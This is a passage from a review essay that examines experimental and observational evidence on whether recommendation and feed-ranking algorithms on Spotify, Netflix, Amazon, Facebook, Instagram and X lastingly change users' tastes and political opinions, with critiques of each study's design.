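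Adomavicius and colleagues found that the effect depended on how reliable people thought the system was. This suggests that beliefs play a part, since a number that served only as an anchor should have the same effect whatever its source. The results on prices are harder to explain as confusion about what the stars mean, but someone may reasonably pay more for an item that a trusted system recommends, even if her taste hasn't changed.

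Ratings can change for reasons that have little to do with taste. Piki, a music app, plays 30-second clips and requires users to rate each one. *Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems* (Shahout, Peisakhovsky and colleagues, 2023) analyses an experiment that randomly assigned users to wait three, six or nine seconds before they could press "like". Longer waits led to fewer likes and more "super-likes", which always took 12 seconds to unlock. The researchers attribute this to people being willing to wait three more seconds once they had already waited nine. Hearing a little more of a song might change someone's opinion of it, but the delay is unlikely to have made people like the music more.

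### After the film

Someone who watches a film because of an inflated prediction finds out for herself whether she likes it. Aridor and colleagues had 402 cases in which a user gave a film an expected rating and then rated it after watching. The two ratings matched on average, though users' expectations were less accurate when they had been less sure. Users had chosen to watch these films, so the result is weak evidence about films they avoided because they expected to dislike them.

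A recommender's mistakes may be harder to detect when its predictions influence users' ratings. Suppose it predicts four stars for a film that a viewer would otherwise give three, and she gives it three and a half after seeing the prediction. The recorded error is half a star instead of a whole one, so the recommender looks more accurate than it is. The distorted rating also goes into the data used to recommend films to other people. Anchoring can therefore make users seem easier to predict, as Krueger and colleagues feared, even if their tastes stay the same.

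Platforms could exploit this only to a limited extent, since Cosley and colleagues found that users could detect systems that manipulated predictions. Changing how ratings are displayed might also reduce the effect. *Reducing Recommender System Biases* (Adomavicius et al., 2019) compared seven displays by shifting real predictions up or down and measuring how far users' own ratings drifted from the original predictions.

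People also learn about similar films by watching one. MovieLens users were more certain about unseen films that resembled ones they had watched. Aridor and colleagues found no such pattern for films that resembled ones the site had only recommended. A recommendation may therefore influence later choices mainly by getting someone to watch the first film. If Netflix persuades Ruth to try a Korean thriller and she enjoys it, she may later pick another that she would have ignored in the same list a month earlier. Her choice has changed, but she may only have discovered a taste she already had.

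## Lasting changes of taste in music, film and shopping

If recommendations change people's tastes, people who received different recommendations should still choose differently after the recommendations stop, or once everyone gets the same ones. Researchers have run very large experiments on music, film and shopping platforms, but most report only what people chose while their recommendations differed. The clearest exception is an experiment with podcasts.

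### Two weeks of podcasts on Spotify

In April 2019 Spotify began a two-week test of personalised podcast recommendations on 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020, *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*). None of them had played or followed a podcast on the service before. Everyone saw a row of ten "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen. For the treated group, a neural network chose the ten using each person's music listening and demographic details. The control group got the ten most popular podcasts among people of their own age group, gender and country. The row disappeared as soon as someone played or followed any podcast.

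Personalisation increased podcast streams by 28.9%, from a very low base. The share of people who played at least one podcast rose from 4.8% to 6.5%, and the researchers estimate that the whole increase in streams came from people who would otherwise have played none.

Each podcast has category tags, such as comedy or true crime, and the researchers used them to measure the variety of each person's listening:

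entropy = −Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ)

where sᵢ is the share of a person's streams in category i. Someone who plays only comedy scores 0, and someone who splits her listening evenly between comedy and true crime scores 0.69. Among people who played any podcasts, the average was 11.5% lower in the treated group. Personalisation had drawn extra people into that group, so the two sets of listeners were not strictly comparable, but the estimate for people who would have listened either way was almost the same. Listeners also became less like one another. A measure of how far each person's mix of categories was from the average mix rose by 6%.

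People can also reach podcasts through Spotify's search page and their saved library, where the experiment changed nothing. If recommendations had affected what people looked for on their own, the effect should have appeared there too.

| Effect of personalisation | Home screen | Elsewhere in the app |
|---|---|---|
| People playing a podcast | +59.2% | +12.6% |
| Podcast streams | +55.8% | +10.5% |
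| Variety per listener | −17.7% | −3.3% |
| Difference between listeners | +14.0% | No significant change |

Holtz and colleagues see the effects elsewhere in the app as a sign that recommendations may influence preferences. A simpler possibility is that many of the extra streams were further episodes of podcasts that people had discovered in the row. The row vanished after the first play, so someone who wanted another episode often had to find the show another way.

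The researchers followed both groups until mid-July. The effects on the amount and variety of listening shrank quickly, and some disappeared, both on the home screen and elsewhere. Over this period the two groups saw almost exactly the same number of podcast recommendations on the home screen, so this was close to a same-feed comparison. System carry-over would have tended to keep the groups' listening different, because more of the treated listeners now had podcasts in their histories. The fading therefore suggests that neither the recommender's records nor the listeners' tastes had changed much.

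The comparison has some weaknesses. In late May, Spotify gave the personalised row to everyone, so the control group may have partly caught up, though this can't explain a fall in the weeks before. The two groups may also have seen different podcasts, even if they saw the same number of recommendations. During the experiment, the margin of error on the number of people playing podcasts was about a twelfth of the effect. If the later estimates were equally precise, a lasting effect less than about a twelfth the size of the original could have gone unnoticed. Two weeks with a list of ten podcasts is also a very mild treatment, especially as more than 93% of the treated group never played one.

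### Learning to like electronic music

In *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022) tried to change people's attitudes to a kind of music they rarely played. They recruited 110 Spotify users aged 18 to 42 in Italy, Spain and Portugal who did not often listen to electronic music. After four weeks without treatment, participants listened to a three-minute mix every weekday for four weeks. Half heard a different genre of electronic music each day, and the other half heard only trance. All participants completed a final questionnaire after another four weeks without treatment.

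Porcaro and colleagues measured openness by asking people whether they would be willing to listen to an hour of electronic music once a month, once a fortnight, once a week, twice a week or every day. Each "yes" earned a point, up to five. Scores were slightly higher at the end of the listening period than at the start (p = 0.05), but four weeks later they were no longer significantly higher (p = 0.16). The researchers infer that exposure makes people more open to a genre and that the effect fades quickly once they stop listening.

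The evidence for either half of that claim is thin. The median score was 4 out of 5 at all three points, which left little room for improvement. A result that is significant in one month but not in another doesn't show a decline between them. Every group heard electronic music, so the early rise could have come from taking part in a study about it and answering the same questions repeatedly. The twenty mixes totaled only an hour of listening. Hearing varied genres rather than only trance made no detectable difference to openness.

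The randomised comparison showed a clearer effect on beliefs. At the start, 79% of the varied group disagreed that electronic music mostly uses acoustic instruments. After the listening period only about half disagreed, and this was still true four weeks later. Opinions in the trance group hardly moved. The people who had heard more of the genre changed their idea of what it sounds like, but they did not become measurably more willing to listen to it than the trance group.

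The varied group was also more curious than the trance group, although it seemed to like the music slightly less. After each mix, participants could open a playlist of the full tracks. A median of 15 people per session did so in the varied group, against 9 in the trance group. A platform that counted opened playlists as a sign of taste would have wrongly concluded that the varied group liked the music more.

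Looking back at the end of the study, participants reported a clearer change. On a five-point scale, they rated their openness at an average of 2.9 before the study and 3.5 after it. People may expect a twelve-week music study to have changed them, so the answers they gave at the time are better evidence. Neither set of answers shows what participants chose to play.

### What counts as a listener's own choice

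Records of ordinary listening cover much longer periods. *Follow the guides* (Villermet, Poiroux and colleagues, 2021) analysed a year of listening by 8,639 French subscribers to the streaming service Deezer, about 51 million plays. It sorted the plays into three types: songs that an algorithm suggested, songs from playlists by Deezer's editors, and songs that listeners found or had saved themselves, which it calls "organic".

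Most listeners relied little on recommendations. About 62% belonged to a group whose typical member chose 94% of plays themselves. In the group that relied most on algorithms, which made up 11% of listeners, the typical member chose 36% of plays themselves.

The researchers measured repetition by dividing the number of different songs a person played by the total number of plays. A listener who plays 40 songs a total of 100 times scores 0.4, and a lower score means more repetition. At similar levels of activity, the most organic listeners repeated songs more than the others. But listeners of every type generally repeated songs most in the mode they used most. Villermet and colleagues conclude that the link between recommendations and variety depends on the user. The people they compared may have differed from the start, since someone who likes new music has a good reason to use recommendations.

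An observational study of Spotify by Anderson and colleagues (2020) seems to suggest the opposite. As Holtz and colleagues describe it, people listened to more varied music when they chose it themselves than when the algorithm did, and those whose listening became more varied had moved away from the algorithm. The two results may be compatible, because the Deezer measure counts only repetition, so someone who plays forty similar trance tracks once each gets the highest possible score.

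These records also can't easily show whether recommendations have a lasting effect, because recommendations can influence "organic" listening. If a listener saves a song the algorithm played for her and replays it from her own playlist for the rest of the year, Deezer records each replay as her own choice. Villermet and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and leave how songs move between the three modes to future work. Tracking those songs could show how much recommendations shape later listening, but replaying one saved song is weak evidence of a new taste. The listener would also need to start choosing similar songs that the algorithm had never played her.

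*Changing Their Tune* (Datta, Knox and Bronnenberg, 2018) treats people's adoption of streaming as a natural experiment. Holtz and colleagues cite it among the evidence that new digital technologies can influence the type and variety of what people consume. But a new subscriber gets a recommender and a huge catalogue at the same time, at no extra cost per song. She might listen to more kinds of music simply because she no longer has to buy each album. To isolate a change in taste, researchers would need to offer the same songs on the same terms to people who had taken up streaming and people who hadn't.

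### Better recommendations at Netflix

Netflix has run a far larger experiment on how recommendations affect the mix of films and programmes people watch. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compares two groups drawn from 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other got every improvement Netflix released during the period.

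The improvements moved viewing away from the most popular 5% of titles and towards moderately popular ones. They hardly affected the least popular half of the catalogue. The study's concentration index is the sum of each title's squared share of the total. If four films each get a quarter of all plays, the index is 0.25. If one gets 70% and the others 10% each, it is 0.52. The improvements reduced the index by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays.

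Viewing hours also rose by 0.37%, and the number of different titles watched per person rose by 1.2%. Subscribers gave more titles a thumbs up, although a slightly smaller share of the titles they played received one. The ratio of positive to negative ratings did not measurably change. The researchers suggest that better recommendations led people to watch some extra titles that they liked a little less than their usual choices.

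Aridor and colleagues explain the shift with a model in which tastes don't change. Each viewer has one title that would suit her best, and the recommender tries to identify it. When it has too little information, it recommends a hit. A better algorithm mainly helps viewers who would prefer a moderately popular title, because fans of the biggest hits were already getting suitable recommendations and the least popular titles have too few viewers for the system to learn much. As in Zielnicki and colleagues' model, recommending a title adds to its value for the viewer. Even with fixed tastes, the model correctly predicts that viewing will rise overall and shift towards the middle of the catalogue.

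That doesn't rule out such a change, which the trial did not test for. All the published results come from the 60 days when the groups had different recommenders, and none compare the groups on the same feed afterwards. All six authors worked for Netflix.

Sohn, Kim and Lee (2026), in *When Personalization Expands Markets*, report a similar experiment with 400,000 users of a platform for serialised content. Over 91 days, they compared personalised recommendations for its 714 titles with recommendations based on popularity. Personalisation increased total use, paid use and the number of new titles people tried, and it made consumption less concentrated. Sohn and colleagues argue that a new series needn't replace an old one, because single episodes require little commitment and people can follow several series while waiting for new instalments.

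The paper describes personalisation as activating "latent demand", which implies that people already had the tastes it served. The results cover only the 91 days of the experiment, so they can't confirm this. A follow-up would also have to account for people who are halfway through a series and may continue just to find out what happens. A better test of their tastes would be whether they started other series of the same kind.

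### Why variety can rise and fall at once

In the Spotify, Netflix and serial-content experiments, personalisation or better recommendations spread consumption more widely across the catalogue. Lee and Hosanagar (2019) found the reverse in an earlier retail experiment. According to Holtz and colleagues, introducing a recommender in that experiment maintained or increased the variety of each person's purchases but reduced variety across the whole population.

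A recommender can increase the variety of products each shopper buys while reducing the variety the shop sells overall. Suppose four shoppers each buy one product, A, B, C and D respectively. A recommender then leads all of them to buy A and B instead. Each shopper now buys two products rather than one, but the shop sells only two products rather than four. Porcaro and colleagues similarly say that Lee and Hosanagar's customers explored new items but tended to explore the same ones as each other.

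Holtz and colleagues suggest that the results conflict partly because they measured categories of podcast while Lee and Hosanagar measured sales of individual products. This can't be the whole explanation, because personalisation also made listening less concentrated among individual podcasts. In an appendix, Holtz and colleagues report that it reduced the Gini coefficient for streams per podcast from 0.69 to 0.64. This coefficient is 0 when every podcast gets the same number of streams and approaches 1 when a single podcast gets them all.

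The comparison group probably matters more. Spotify and the serial platform compared personalised recommendations with lists of popular items, which direct many people to the same few choices. Almost any personalised list would spread consumption more widely. Lee and Hosanagar instead studied the introduction of a recommender, which can concentrate purchases if shoppers previously found products in many ways.

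None of these changes in variety is evidence of a change in taste by itself, because the recommendations differed too.

### Shoppers who went looking

Online shoppers who get poor recommendations can search for what they want instead. In *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this behavior among 555,800 customers of a large online marketplace on an ordinary day in the summer of 2019. For the treated group, the marketplace chose homepage recommendations by popularity instead of personal data. The share of recommended products that people clicked on fell from 4.5% to 1.1%.

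These customers looked at 7% more products in search results than the control group did. Their extra spending through search made up for 53% of the spending lost from recommendations, but their extra clicks made up for only 7% of the lost clicks. Many of the lost clicks may have been idle browsing, while customers who had something to buy found it through search.

This was clearest for clothes, where the treated group saw 91% fewer items among their recommendations and looked at 9% more through search. Yuan and colleagues found that people compensated in this way only in categories that already interested them, judging by their clicks in the previous month. They also typed longer and more specific searches. *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search?* reports the same substitution in reverse. In that retail field experiment, shoppers used the site's other search tools less once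 recommendations were available.

The clothing result is good evidence that some wants persist when recommendations change, but it doesn't show where those wants came from. Users' interest in clothes was measured from their clicks during a month when the marketplace was still personalising its recommendations, which may have helped create that interest. The YouTube experiment with counterfactual bots had the same limitation, because it also took a person's history as given.

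Groceries and furniture showed the opposite effect. The popularity-based recommendations included over four times as many of these items, and the treated group looked at 26% more of them through search. This is closer to a change in what people want, since the search engine worked the same way for both groups. Yuan and colleagues call it "demand formation". For example, a customer who came for a coat might notice some cushions and then search for more.

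A shopper who searched for cushions may have liked them all along and just remembered that she needed some. Remembering is also more likely than a change of taste for items such as garbage bags, which the marketplace includes in its grocery category. The experiment lasted one day, so it can't show whether anyone was still searching for cushions a week later.

According to Yuan and colleagues, an older study by Häubl and Murray (2003) found that including a particular product feature in a recommender made that feature more important to shoppers, and that the effect persisted when they later chose without the recommender. This is consistent with a lasting change in preference. But shoppers could also have taken the feature's inclusion as a sign that it affected quality, in which case the recommender changed their beliefs rather than their preferences.

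### Twenty years of book ratings

Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, used about 51 million Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 to study whether Amazon's recommender had made it harder for people to change their preferences. He adapted a measure called "barrier to exit", which Rakova and Chowdhury proposed in 2019.

The measure starts with a score for each reader's interest in a category, such as thrillers, during a given period:

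score = Σ (fit with the category × stars)

The sum covers every book the reader rated in that period. Her normal range extends two standard deviations either side of her recent average. If her score goes above this range and later falls below it, she counts as having changed her preference. The barrier to exit is the sum of her scores in between. Suppose her thriller score rises above the range, is 12, 9 and 6 in the next three periods, and then drops below the range. Her barrier is 27. If the score had dropped below the range after the first of those periods, her barrier would have been 12.

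After adjusting for how many books people rated and for differences between readers and categories, Rystrøm found that barriers rose significantly over the two decades. Amazon's recommendations may have increasingly held people to their old tastes. But the data don't include recommendations, so the cause could also be anything else that changed over those years, such as the range of books on sale or the kinds of people who post ratings.

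The score is also a poor measure of what people like. It adds up stars, so a reader who gives three thrillers one star each gets the same score as a reader who gives one thriller three stars. Amazon's data did not include readers' judgements of how well a book fits a category, so Rystrøm had to estimate this from how often category labels appear together.

The biggest problem with the measure is that it can be calculated only for people who changed their preferences, and just 50,626 users met the conditions. If a recommender trapped someone so completely that she never stopped reading thrillers, she would have no barrier to exit in the data, so the measure could miss the people most affected. Rystrøm acknowledges that the sample is unrepresentative and that the measure may not capture difficulty in changing preferences.

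### Tastes that take years

The Amazon data cover enough time for tastes to change, but only the experiments can identify causes, and the longest of these, on the serial platform, lasted three months. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Knight argues that such tests may be far too short and summarises a model he published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026.

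The model builds on an idea that the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy developed in 1988, that past experience of something can make people enjoy it more. Knight adds that enjoyment rises only up to a point as a style becomes familiar, then falls as the style becomes stale.

An invented formula shows how this could mislead a music service:

enjoyment = quality + 0.4k − 0.01k²

where k is the number of months a listener has been hearing a style regularly. Enjoyment peaks at 20 months. Suppose a listener has already reached that point with a familiar style of quality 4, and the service starts playing her an unfamiliar style of quality 5 as well.

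| Months since the new style was introduced | Enjoyment of new style | Enjoyment of familiar style |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| 12 | 8.4 | 6.6 |
| 20 | 9.0 | 4.0 |

A three-month test would show that she prefers the familiar style, and the service would drop the new one. If the service had waited, the new style would have overtaken the familiar one after seven and a half months. The test measures her enjoyment correctly but ends before her taste has time to develop.

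Knight gives the example of hip-hop, which began at parties in the Bronx in 1973 and took decades to become the best-selling music in the United States. He argues that if an algorithm had tested it in 1978 on people used to disco and funk, engagement would have been low and the algorithm would have stopped promoting it.

Even with plenty of data, a service may make a second mistake: treating enjoyment as a fixed fact about the music, when it partly depends on what the service has played before. The service then keeps playing familiar styles, correctly predicts how quickly listeners will tire of them, and never collects the evidence that would show that an unfamiliar style is better. Its predictions can be extremely accurate as long as it doesn't change its behaviour. Krueger and colleagues worried that a recommender might gain accuracy by making people easier to predict. In Knight's model,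 a recommender with no incentive to change listeners can still serve them badly, even if its predictions are accurate.

He therefore concludes that less precise recommendations can make listeners better off in the long run, because the mistakes give them a break from familiar music and introduce them to unfamiliar music. Too many mistakes make listeners worse off, because the service then ignores useful information about what they like.

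These results come from theory and simulation, not from tests on real listeners. The model's main results depend on how quickly tastes develop and wear out, which nobody has measured on a streaming service. Knight points out that 2025 was the first year since 2011 in which no superhero film earned more than $700 million worldwide, and attributes this to audiences having seen too many. Weaker films or stronger competition could also explain it.

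The model also suggests that more exposure to folk music would increase enjoyment among people who were new to it and reduce enjoyment among people who had already heard a great deal. These changes could cancel out, so a same-feed comparison would find no average effect even though everyone's taste had changed. To avoid this, a service could group listeners by their initial familiarity with folk and randomly assign some in each group to hear more of it. The experiment could run as long as Pandora's 21-month advertising test and end with everyone choosing from the same list of songs.

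## Switching the feed algorithm off and on at Facebook, Instagram and X

Most of the experiments on music, films and shopping changed one set of recommendations and counted what people chose. Researchers studying politics have switched whole ranking systems off and on for weeks or months, recording what people did and asking about their opinions. The results seem to conflict. Switching off the algorithm for Facebook and Instagram users in 2020 had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. Switching on X's algorithm for some users in 2023 moved their opinions to the right, but switching it off for others did not move opinions to the left.

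### Three months of a different Facebook

The Facebook and Instagram experiments ran from late September to late December 2020, around the American presidential election. Outside academics conducted them with Meta, which owns both platforms. In the best known experiment, the political scientist Andrew Guess and colleagues gave a random group of users a chronological feed and kept the usual ranking for the others. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) reports a sample of 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users.

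People with the chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that they moved some of that time to other platforms, with increases of 36% on TikTok and 20% on YouTube. On Facebook, the share of posts they saw from sources the study classed as untrustworthy rose by more than two-thirds, while the share of uncivil posts fell by almost half.

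Their attitudes did not measurably change. They were about as divided on political issues as the control group, and about as hostile towards the other party (affective polarisation). The researchers also found no differences in what people knew about the election or whether they voted.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) left the feed algorithm on but changed how it ranked posts. For half of 23,377 users, Facebook moved down all posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. The experiment tested the "echo chamber" idea that people become more extreme because they hear mostly from their own side. On an average day, the treated group saw 92 posts from like-minded sources, compared with 143 in the control group.

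The two experiments changed the mix of sources in different ways. The figures below are shares of what people saw on Facebook. The last figure for the chronological feed is 100% minus the other two.

| Political leaning of the source | Usual ranking | Chronological feed | Like-minded sources moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the user's | 53.7% | 48.1% | 36.2% |
| Opposite to the user's | 20.7% | 18.7% | 27.9% |
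| Neither | 25.6% | 33.2% | 35.9% |

Nyhan and colleagues surveyed people after the election, while their feeds still differed, and compared the groups on eight main measures. These included affective polarisation, extreme views and belief in false claims that suited the person's own side. For seven of the eight, the estimated effect was no more than 0.03 standard deviations in either direction. The other estimate, for how closely people's votes and views of candidates matched their ideology, was 0.056 and less precise. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on all eight. They also looked for effects within groups, such as liberals, conservatives and people with little political knowledge. None of these 272 estimates was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

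People with the new feed engaged less with like-minded sources in total, because they saw fewer posts from them, but they commented on or reshared a higher proportion of the posts they did see. Nyhan and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to seek out material that fits their views. Alternatively, the strong demotion may have left only the most appealing like-minded posts near the top of the feed. People would then respond to a higher proportion of them without becoming any keener on their own side.

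A further experiment removed all reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds for three months. These users saw much less political news and clicked on partisan news much less often. Again the researchers found no change in political attitudes, but Princeton SPIA reports that people without reshares knew less about the news. Guess explained that more of the reshared news came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

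One reason for the lack of effect on attitudes may be that Facebook shows most people little politics. Political posts made up 6.9% of what the median American user saw, and news made up 6.7%. People also get political information from television, friends and other websites, so a large change in the ranking could be a small change in the total they receive.

The experiments also began after most participants had used a ranked feed for years. If Facebook had made someone more partisan by 2015, three months of milder posts in 2020 might not have reversed that. Nyhan and colleagues say their design cannot capture such cumulative effects. They found no sign that the results depended on how long someone had been on Facebook, but this is a weak check because even recent members had used the ranked feed since joining.

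People with a chronological feed also still had friends whose feeds were ranked, so the algorithm could influence what they saw through those friends' posts and reshares. Iyer lists this among the limitations that Guess and colleagues gave. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) objects more broadly that polarisation emerges from the way people interact, so randomised trials on separate individuals are a poor way to study it.

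### The emergency changes of November 2020

Meta altered the ranking during the experiments. It made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, and several of them reduced the visibility of untrustworthy news. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Guess and colleagues did not report these changes, which affected the control group's feed.

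The change matters most for the finding about untrustworthy sources. Guess and colleagues reported that content from these sources made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological feed, which seemed to suggest that Facebook's algorithm protects people from misinformation. Using separate Meta data on views of news links, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% during a period that began on 3 November and overlapped with the experiment. They conclude that the emergency changes could explain a considerable part of the reported difference between the feeds.

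As a rough calculation, suppose that 100 of every 1,000 posts in the chronological feed came from untrustworthy sources. The ranked feed would then have contained 59. If the emergency changes had reduced the ranked feed's number by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78 (59 ÷ 0.76), still 22% fewer than the chronological feed. The emergency changes probably contributed less than this, because nearly half of the experiment took place before 3 November.

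This calculation combines two definitions of "untrustworthy". Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted every post by a source with two or more reports against it. Bagchi and colleagues also say a surge in election misinformation may have hidden part of the drop, which would make their estimate too low. Outsiders don't know when Meta made most of the 63 changes or what each one did, so they cannot calculate the effect properly.

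Guess and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, acknowledging that a comparison with a different ranking system might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues reply that this caveat doesn't cover a control condition that changed halfway through the study, and that the findings might not hold if someone repeated the study at an ordinary time.

The objection also applies to the findings on attitudes, but less directly. The control group had a feed that Meta had temporarily made cleaner, so the experiment does not show how people's attitudes under the ordinary algorithm would have compared with those under a chronological feed in November and December. Bagchi and colleagues present no evidence that attitudes would have differed. Their criticism has less force against Nyhan's experiment, because both groups had a ranked feed and the difference in like-minded posts held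 steady for almost the whole three months.

### The experiment on X

The Meta experiments could only test removing the algorithm, since almost all users already had it. X allowed a different test because, in 2023, its users could choose between a ranked "For you" tab, which includes posts from accounts they don't follow, and a chronological "Following" tab. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this choice to run two experiments at once, without the company's help (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026).

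The polling company YouGov recruited American adults who used X at least several times a month. At the start, 76% were using the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, between July and September. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about half of those who started on each feed had been assigned to switch to the other, and the rest had stayed where they were.

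The table gives the results for each group. Republican priorities are scored from 0 to 100, according to how highly a person ranked issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. The other rows are percentages of people.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in group | 626 | 580 | 1,918 | 1,841 |
| Republican priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
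| Investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Used X no less than before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |

Switching the algorithm on raised the score for Republican priorities by 4.7 points. It also raised the share of people who considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable by 5.5 points, and negative sentiment towards Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, by 7.4. To guard against singling out chance results, the researchers also combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index, which moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21).

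People changed their minds about particular issues and events, but the algorithm had no detectable effect on which party they identified with or on their hostility towards the other party. The estimated effect on these two outcomes combined was almost exactly zero.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effects. The combined index moved by only 0.02 standard deviations, in the conservative direction. A small sample is unlikely to explain this, because the switch-off experiment had three times as many people as the switch-on experiment and was easily large enough to detect a liberal shift of 0.12. Chance is also a poor explanation for the asymmetry. If the two effects were equal and opposite, they would add up to zero, but the published estimates add up to 0.14, with a standard error of about 0.05.

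After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithm or away from it had opinions similar to those of people who had used it all along. Only those who had never used it during the experiment differed. That is what one would expect if the algorithm changes opinions within weeks and the change lasts. But people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in many ways, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

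The effects seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample was too small to compare these groups reliably.

### What the algorithm showed people

Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one. The share of liberal posts differed much less, at 32.0% in the chronological feed and 33.0% in the ranked one. Liberal posts were about twice as common as conservative posts in both feeds, in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans.

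Ranking changed the kinds of accounts in the feed more than the political balance. News organisations supplied 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed but 11.3% in the ranked one. The share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, and the share from entertainment accounts rose from 42.4% to 51.6%.

Among Republicans and independents, conservative posts increased from 52.4% to 54.2% of political content. A change that small seems unlikely to have shifted their opinions by itself. They may have responded more to getting their politics from activists instead of news organisations, or to spending more time on X. The experiment changed all three at once, so it cannot show which one mattered.

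Among Democrats, the conservative share of political content rose from 5.4% to 9.3%, a larger increase, yet their opinions barely moved. One reason may be that X's algorithm apparently learned from replies to amplify posts that conflicted with users' values, a pattern Epstein and colleagues found. Mint's *Not impressed with a political post on X?* reports that Democrats replied to such posts more often than other users did. Some of the extra conservative posts in Democrats' feeds may therefore have been ones they wanted to argue with. Epstein's data are observational and come from a year after the experiment, so this is only a possible explanation.

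### Follow lists as a route to lasting change

Milli and colleagues pointed out that users tend to follow accounts the algorithm has shown them, and that posts from those accounts keep appearing in the chronological feed after users turn the algorithm off.

Gauthier and colleagues tested this by collecting the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed at the end of the study. Among the 556 who had started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account than those who stayed on it (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 7.0). The clearest increase was in following conservative activists. The researchers found no significant change in how many people followed liberal accounts or news organisations.

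They then compared the chronological feeds of people who had been using the algorithm with those of people who had never switched. Conservative accounts wrote roughly 24% of the posts in the first group's feeds and 15% in the second's, a difference of 9 percentage points. The true difference could be anywhere from 2.6 to 15.5 points. The two groups' chronological feeds had shown no such difference before the experiment.

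This is direct evidence that a few weeks of ranking can change what someone sees after the ranking is turned off. In the notation used earlier, a person who leaves the algorithm returns to an altered menu, M₀′, rather than her old one, M₀. The effect resembles system carry-over, except that the past is recorded in her own follow list, which she can inspect and edit, rather than in a recommender's record of her clicks, which is much harder to see.

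A new follow is weaker evidence of a new taste, because someone who had always enjoyed a certain kind of commentary might follow an activist as soon as the algorithm showed him to her. Her feed would then have changed to suit preferences she already had. To detect a change of taste, researchers would have to let both groups choose from the same set of accounts.

### Does the change last?

Gauthier and colleagues conclude that initial exposure to the algorithm has persistent effects on political attitudes and on which accounts people follow. Their evidence for this is indirect. After the people who switched to the algorithm had spent seven weeks on it, the researchers surveyed them and then collected their follow lists. They did not return them to the chronological feed and survey them again later.

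The claim rests instead on the other participants, who were already using the algorithm when the study began. Those who switched it off went on following much the same accounts and holding much the same opinions as those who kept it on. The researchers infer that the algorithm had influenced these people earlier and that the influence lasted. That is plausible, but the researchers did not observe these people before they first used the algorithm, so the study cannot show that their opinions had ever changed.

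The asymmetry could also come from differences between the two groups of users. Those on the chronological feed had actively chosen it. On average they were a year and a half older than the others, more likely to have been to college and more likely to use X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on traits like these, and the asymmetry remained. But they acknowledge that the groups may also differ in ways the survey didn't measure, such as how much control people want over their feed, and that this might affect how they react to an algorithm. If so, most X users might never have been as responsive as the 580 who switched it on.

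Another reason for caution is that turning the algorithm off did not reverse what turning it on did to people's feeds. Among the 599 participants who ran the browser extension at the end, switching the algorithm on raised the share of conservative posts by 0.35 standard deviations. Switching it off brought back many posts from news organisations but did not significantly change the conservative share, probably in part because of follow lists. People who left the algorithm therefore still saw about as much conservative material as before, which may be why their opinions stayed the same. We can learn little from this result about whether those opinions would last if the material disappeared.

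A direct test would put the people who had switched to the algorithmic feed back on the chronological feed for several months and then survey them again. Half could keep the accounts they had followed during the experiment, and half could go back to their old lists. If opinions stayed more conservative only among those who kept the new accounts, the cause would be continuing exposure to those accounts. If opinions stayed more conservative in both groups, seven weeks of the algorithm would have changed people in a way that no longer depended on their feeds.

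About 85% of the study's participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and the main results compare people by the feed they were assigned, whether or not they kept to it. Around a fifth dropped out, and the rate was slightly higher among those who had to change feeds. The researchers calculated how far this could have distorted the results and concluded that it did not explain them. The immediate effect of switching the algorithm on is therefore reasonably well supported for people like those 580, but its persistence is still an inference.

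### Moving hostile posts up and down

A chronological feed differs from a ranked one in many ways. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) changed only one aspect of X's ranked feed. *Science* published the final version in 2025.

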